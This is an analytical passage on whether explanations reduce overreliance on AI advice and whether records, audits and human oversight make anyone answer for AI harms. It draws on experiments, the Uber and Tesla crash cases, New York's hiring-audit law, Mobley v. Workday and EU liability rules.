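Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people who rely too much on AI weigh the effort of checking its answers against what they gain by it, rather than simply being careless. They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to pick a maze's true exit from four candidates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Its explanation highlighted a path to the exit it recommended. When the recommendation was wrong,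 the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance. Solving such a maze alone takes a long time, but checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall is quick. Further studies found that explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. A list such as "left, up, right" is much harder to check than a coloured line. The studies also found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one paid more.

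### What the studies of 2025 and 2026 add

Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Two thirds of the studies used questionnaires. The analysis doesn't separate warranted from unwarranted trust, so a higher correlation would not necessarily show that explanations help users trust a system when they should. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found no significant difference in decision-making performance between people who had AI advice with explanations and people who had it without.

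Recent experiments often show the same pattern as the 40 loan cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

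Better kinds of explanation might still help. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested counterfactuals that give ranges instead of single values, much like the explanation cards described earlier. They asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with an AI's help. Each person received no explanation, SHAP values, an ordinary counterfactual, or a counterfactual with ranges. A counterfactual with ranges might, for example, give a range of living areas that would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000.

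People who saw ranges came closer to the true price than people who saw no explanation, and in a later round they more often let the AI estimate the price for them. Neither SHAP values nor ordinary counterfactuals had a significant effect. But the differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant, so the case for ranges over single values is still weak. People who saw ranges were also no better at predicting the AI's estimates, and the increase in reliance disappeared when the screen hid three of the ten features.

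Röber and colleagues treat this reliance as trust demonstrated by people's choices. It probably improved accuracy, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But the experiment did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it can't show whether people relied on the AI in the right cases. It is therefore unknown whether the added trust was warranted under the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose.

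Language models usually give reasons without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with answers from an invented model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column below shows the average share of questions people got right.

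| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers less, but lowered agreement with wrong ones, and people did best with sources alone. (They agreed with wrong answers so often because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.)

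People clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never did. Those who clicked were right more often, especially when the model was wrong. In those cases, they found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't click. More careful people probably click more often, which may explain some of this difference.

Flaws in an explanation can also protect users from trusting a wrong answer. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. A model that got better at writing consistent explanations, but not at giving correct answers, would remove this clue.

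If people rarely click on links, the evidence can go next to the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy spent on building it, and had them judge each verdict. For each claim, participants could click to open two documents the AI had used, on the same screen as the verdict. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

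Participants accepted 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. These rates did not differ significantly whether the AI explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation. Participants who got no explanation opened more of the evidence, which suggests that explanations partly replace checking. The result is encouraging, but every participant had the evidence, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the evidence helped. Rejecting a verdict was also easy, because participants only had to ask for more research, not find the answer themselves.

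Warren and colleagues also found that people who trusted the system more used its explanations more, while those who trusted it less used the evidence more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same statistics but interprets the questionnaire answers behind them as "subjective reliance" instead of trust.

### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld offer the best account of these mixed results. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. A path through a maze does this completely, since anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a beer review don't allow full verification, because a reader still has to read the rest to know whether they are typical of the review. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

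A loan decision is partly such a task. The loan officer can't verify a prediction of default, because he won't know the outcome for a year or more. If the screen shows that low income added 0.3 to an applicant's risk score, he learns what raised the score but not whether it is right. He can, however, check the facts behind it. If the screen shows her recorded income of €12,000 next to her payslip for €21,000, he can catch the mistake in seconds. An explanation designed for him should therefore put the recorded facts and their sources first.

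Even a verifiable explanation helps only if checking it is worth the effort compared with the alternatives. The officer can accept the score with no effort, so on a busy afternoon he won't spend ten minutes checking the explanation. It may also be useless if he could judge the case just as quickly on his own, as with the small mazes.

Stakes also matter, but only when they are the user's own. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid people more for right answers, whereas a wrongful loan refusal mainly harms the applicant. A loan officer whose manager counts overrides as a fault has a reason not to look for errors. A lender could change this incentive without modifying the system by recording justified overrides as good work.

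There is little evidence on whether expertise helps. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and 7 of the experiments only simulated the AI. Experience may not help, since *Does More Advice Help?* cites a study in which explanations led people who reported more familiarity with a task to follow the system too readily. The benefit of explanations seems to depend on whether the user can recognise the particular error. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations improved performance on the model's mistakes only for book reviews, where most people working alone judged those cases correctly.

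### A trust requirement that someone could test

Past loans make poor test cases for a requirement on reliance, because luck affects who defaults. An officer who approved someone with an accurate score of 0.1 was not wrong to follow the model, even if that person later defaulted. It is better to plant errors in files, so that everyone running the test knows which advice is unsound. A lender could then replace "users shall trust the system" with this:

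| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Users | 60 loan officers who use the model at work, half of them, chosen at random, with the explanation |
| Cases | 40 files each, with payslips and bank statements; in 10 of them a planted fault, such as a mistyped income, has reversed the model's advice |
| Conditions | The usual screen and the usual time per file |
| Limit on overreliance | Officers with the explanation follow at most 20% of the unsound advice |
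| Limit on underreliance | They reject at most 10% of the sound advice |
| Condition for keeping the explanation | They follow less of the unsound advice than officers without it, by more than chance would explain |

Both limits are needed, because an officer who followed every score would meet the limit on underreliance, and one who rejected every score would meet the limit on overreliance. The 20% limit on overreliance is ambitious, given that people in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues followed 48% of wrong suggestions even with the better designs.

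The test doesn't ask officers to decide before they see the advice, although relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can't be calculated without that first decision. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used two or more steps. But Buçinca and colleagues used deciding first as a way to reduce overreliance, so including it in the test will understate overreliance at a lender whose officers don't normally decide first. If the lender makes deciding first part of its daily routine, it can add the step to the test and calculate both measures.

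Sixty officers make a total of 300 decisions on unsound advice in each half of the test. That is enough to estimate the difference between the halves to within about six percentage points, though the margin is somewhat wider because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. With only ten such cases, as in the example of the 40 loans, a fall from four rejected errors to two could easily be chance. A small lender might have to run the test jointly with other lenders that use the same model.

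Planted faults cover only errors that an officer could find in a file. The lender still needs a fairness metric to detect whether the model overestimates the risk of everyone in group A. Officers may also be more alert in a test where a quarter of the files are faulty than at work, where faults are rarer. The lender can check this by occasionally adding an invented application with a planted fault to the ordinary queue. If officers keep missing such faults, the lender can't count their review as a safeguard for applicants, even if the officers say they trust the system.

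## Whether records, audits and human oversight make anyone answer for harm

A loan officer who keeps missing a model's errors gives applicants little protection, but the lender can still point to the officer's signature when somebody complains. Logs and audits can likewise meet a requirement without making anyone answer for a wrongful refusal.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's view that accountability requires a forum that can question a party about its conduct, judge its answers and possibly punish it. The forum may be a court, a regulator or even a journalist. The value of a log therefore depends on who can demand it and what they can do with it.

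### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from answering for harm done with computers. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated these barriers for machine learning.

One is the problem of many hands. One team at the lender may define default, another train the model and a third set the threshold, and their model may build on one that another company trained for general use. If the general model is unsuited to loans, its maker can blame the lender for misusing it, and the lender can blame the maker for not stating its limits. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. The trail of records described earlier is one way to trace them.

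Programmers have also long excused errors as bugs that no large program can avoid. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because even a good model makes mistakes. The lender can then treat its 250 wrong refusals in group B as statistically unavoidable.

People can use the computer as a scapegoat. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If it performs as promised, its engineers can dismiss each mistake as part of the expected 6%, even though people decided that 94% was good enough. Cooper and colleagues make a similar complaint about Northpointe. The company answered the charge of bias in COMPAS by pointing out that fairness metrics conflict, which is true, but someone still had to choose which errors to accept.

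The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Companies protect their models as trade secrets but disclaim responsibility for them in their terms of service. Some blame users for misusing a product whose proper use was never made clear. Cooper and colleagues say this happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot.

Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some of these harms, which means the party best placed to prevent the harm must pay for it even without proof of fault. This would compensate victims and give companies a reason to take care. But it may not make a company answer for the harm, because a company that settles a claim on confidential terms may never explain what happened.

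### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that sometimes no one may be responsible for harm, which is a deeper problem than people evading responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that they can't control a machine whose behaviour they can't predict. A machine that learns from experience may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen, so neither seems fairly to blame if it causes harm. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a responsibility gap.

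This doesn't describe the lender very well. The lender can't predict which good payers its model will refuse, but it can estimate how many, and it chose the threshold anyway. The argument is stronger for an AI agent that finds its own way of doing a task, though somebody still decided to let the agent act unsupervised.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is any gap, because blame is only one form of responsibility. Even if nobody at the lender deserves blame for a particular refusal, an applicant can ask its designers and managers for their reasons and expect them to put things right. She can ask the same of the officials who allowed the system. The argument is convincing about what these people owe her, but it gives her no way to make them reply.

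John Danaher takes a third position in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. A hospital with one free bed and two dying patients wrongs somebody whatever it does, and whoever decides may feel guilty for years. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare people that guilt. But someone at the hospital still has to choose the machine's rule, and families may want that person to defend it. The argument is weaker for loans, because the lender profits from its approval threshold and could often reduce its errors by paying for better information.

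### Human oversight as a requirement

Lawmakers often try to keep someone responsible by requiring a person to watch the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to credit models from December 2027, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
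- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An inspector can easily check that the loan officer has an override button and a training certificate. But awareness of overreliance doesn't prevent it, and neither article sets a share of errors the officer must catch. To find out whether its oversight was effective, a lender would have to run something like the test with planted faults.

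A more demanding idea is meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners worried that armies would meet a requirement for human control by having a soldier press a button without understanding the target. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who can understand both what the system can do and why others may hold that person responsible.

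The person in control is not necessarily the one closest to the decision. An officer who approves every score without understanding the model fails the second condition, while the head of consumer lending might meet it without opening an applicant's file.

When an automated system fails, blame still tends to fall on the closest person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with little control over the system may absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the system and its makers. A lender could put its loan officers in this position by giving them two minutes per file and disciplining whoever signed a bad refusal.

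Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, which fits the experiments on overreliance. The policies may then do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. Officials can adopt a doubtful model because a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before submitting both to democratic review.

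EU data protection law gives this argument some support. Because the GDPR's protections cover only fully automated decisions, a lender can escape them by adding an officer who weighs the score. If the officer rarely catches errors, the applicant loses rights and gains little in return.

### Two fatal crashes

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, obtained the car's data. Its 2019 report reconstructed the last seconds:

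| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", losing track of her path each time |
| 1.2 | Recognised the danger and began a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

Uber had added the delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake suddenly. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The software didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

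The NTSB named the probable cause as the distraction of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. The agency also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of operators and a failure to guard against the complacency that automation causes. But the NTSB can't punish anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber within two weeks of the crash, so no civil court tried their claims against the company over her death.

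In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Vasquez was at fault, so she isn't a pure example of Elish's crumple zone. But the records also implicated decisions by managers and engineers, and none of those employees faced charges.

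The company did have to answer for harm in a case from Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly hurt Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

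The car had recorded the crash and sent the data to Tesla. According to *The Washington Post* (August 2025), Tesla told the police and the victims' lawyers that it didn't have the data. The lawyers hired a hacker, who recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla then found a copy on its own servers. The company denied that it had hidden the data deliberately. It's impossible to know how much the data influenced the jury, but it let the plaintiffs argue from what the car had detected instead of from McGee's memory.

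In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The U.S. Chamber, a business group, objects in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), its page on the case, that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The page lists the appeal as pending, so Tesla may still pay less or nothing.

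The Tempe and Florida crashes both involved a distracted driver and a company whose design made distraction more dangerous. The evidence in Tempe was, if anything, more complete, but the Florida victims took their claim to trial and could compel Tesla to hand over documents and ask a jury for damages.

### New York's hiring audits

Few people harmed by a hiring model could afford such a lawsuit, so New York City tried making employers publish audit results instead. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers in the city to have certain automated hiring tools independently audited every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares selection rates by sex and ethnic group. The law sets no minimum ratio between those rates, so an employer can publish results showing a large disparity and keep using the tool, although the results might help someone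 sue under another law.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers, and only 11 employers had published both.

Wright and colleagues couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and outsiders can't see how they decided. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null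 compliance", meaning that the public can't tell a company that breaks the law from one the law doesn't cover.

Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fail this threshold, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. The law gives employers a reason to withhold an audit, because a published sign of discrimination could cost them more in court than the theoretical maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. The published audits also left out about a fifth of the ratios because those groups made up less than 2% of the data.

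Most employers rent their tools, so they and their auditors usually can't inspect the vendor's software or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Enforcement depended on complaints from applicants, who had no right to sue under the law and rarely knew that a tool had judged them. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's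 staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies.

The difference shows how much depends on the inspector's skill. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better inspections will catch faulty audits, but they won't reach employers who decide that the law doesn't cover them unless the city can make those employers prove it.

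### Can applicants sue the vendor?

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, but one vendor's software may screen applicants for thousands of employers. *Mobley v. Workday* will test whether the vendor can also be held liable. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

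US discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She reasoned that Workday's software allegedly took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically.

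An agent normally acts under someone's control, but employers can't see how Workday's tools reach their results. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that employers keep the right to control the tools because they can switch off features, overrule results or end the contract. This is a strong answer to the objection. The theory also rests on the words of the statute and the ordinary law of agency, and Chang concludes that it survives the federal government's retreat from disparate impact, including the EEOC's withdrawal of its guidance on AI in hiring. However, Lin's ruling only let the case proceed, so the applicants still have to prove that the software discriminated.

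The case grew in May 2025, when Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim for age discrimination. In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies all the claims and says its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim, as Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

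On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments, most of which are about missing evidence. Members of the collective must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. The data it handed over contain no ages, so the applicants' expert couldn't analyse age. Applicants also report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

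The last argument is weaker than it seems, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Only a comparison of rejection rates by age, with and without the feature, could show whether it made a difference. The other two arguments are more serious for the applicants, who may be unable to prove a real injury if nobody recorded which feature assessed each applicant or how old that applicant was. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

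### Europe's new product liability rules

Gaps in the records help the defendant in that dispute, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, can make them count against the defendant. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not at fault, as under the 1985 directive that this one replaces.

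The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
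- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use

A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a crash like the one in Key Largo happened in the EU with a car sold in 2027. If the manufacturer failed to produce a recording on its servers after a court ordered it to, the court would presume that the car was defective, even if the victims had no hacker to recover the recording. A manufacturer also can't protect itself by recording nothing where the law requires a log, because the directive's preamble explains that a product without the required means of logging counts as breaking a safety requirement. For many AI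 systems, though, the AI Act's duty to log won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

The directive won't help the refused loan applicant, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Under its preamble, neither discrimination nor purely financial loss is grounds for a claim on its own.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have filled part of this gap. It dealt with claims based on fault, and could have covered discrimination where national law allows compensation for it. A court could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. If the company didn't comply, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, the court could also have presumed that this fault had caused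 the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

The proposal would have made proof easier, but the applicant would still have had to establish the lender's fault to get compensation. Without it, she depends on her right to an explanation and on equal-treatment law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected job applicant had no right under that law to see the employer's file on the person it hired. But a court may treat a complete refusal to disclose information as one sign of discrimination. Such a sign is much weaker than a presumption, and judges in different countries may apply it differently.

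### When a record led to an answer

The cases differ more in what people could do with the records than in their quality. Four conditions seem to matter: a duty to disclose the record, a party with the right to bring a claim, an investigator who can interpret the record, and a sanction.

| Case | Duty to disclose | Standing | Skilled investigator | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Met: the NTSB obtained the data | Family settled; prosecutor declined to charge Uber | Met: the NTSB | Probation for the operator, none imposed on Uber |
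| Tesla | Met through the lawsuit, after a hacker found the file | Met: the estate and the survivor | Met: hired by the plaintiffs | $243 million, under appeal |
| New York audits | Only for employers that accept the law covers them | None for applicants under this law | Missing until the comptroller's review | Daily fines, but weak enforcement |
| Workday | Met through the lawsuit, but without data on age | In dispute for 15,000 people | An expert who lacks the data on age | None so far |

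The Tesla case was the only one that met all four conditions, and the only one in which a company had to defend its design before people who could make it pay. Four well-known American cases are not enough to establish a general rule. Crashes are also easier to pursue than discrimination, because the victims know they have been harmed and who was involved.

But the European credit case described earlier supports the same conclusion. CK won her first ruling in 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce it, and more than five years passed before the Court of Justice clarified what the company owed her.

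A financial regulator is better placed than a refused applicant to meet these conditions. It can demand a lender's records, employ people who understand them and impose a fine, and it doesn't have to show that the lender harmed it. But it often has no reason to open one lender's files before another's. Applicants can provide a reason by complaining, but only if they learn from the refusal letter that a model was involved and where to complain. The regulator also has to compare the complaints, since no single letter reveals a gap between groups.
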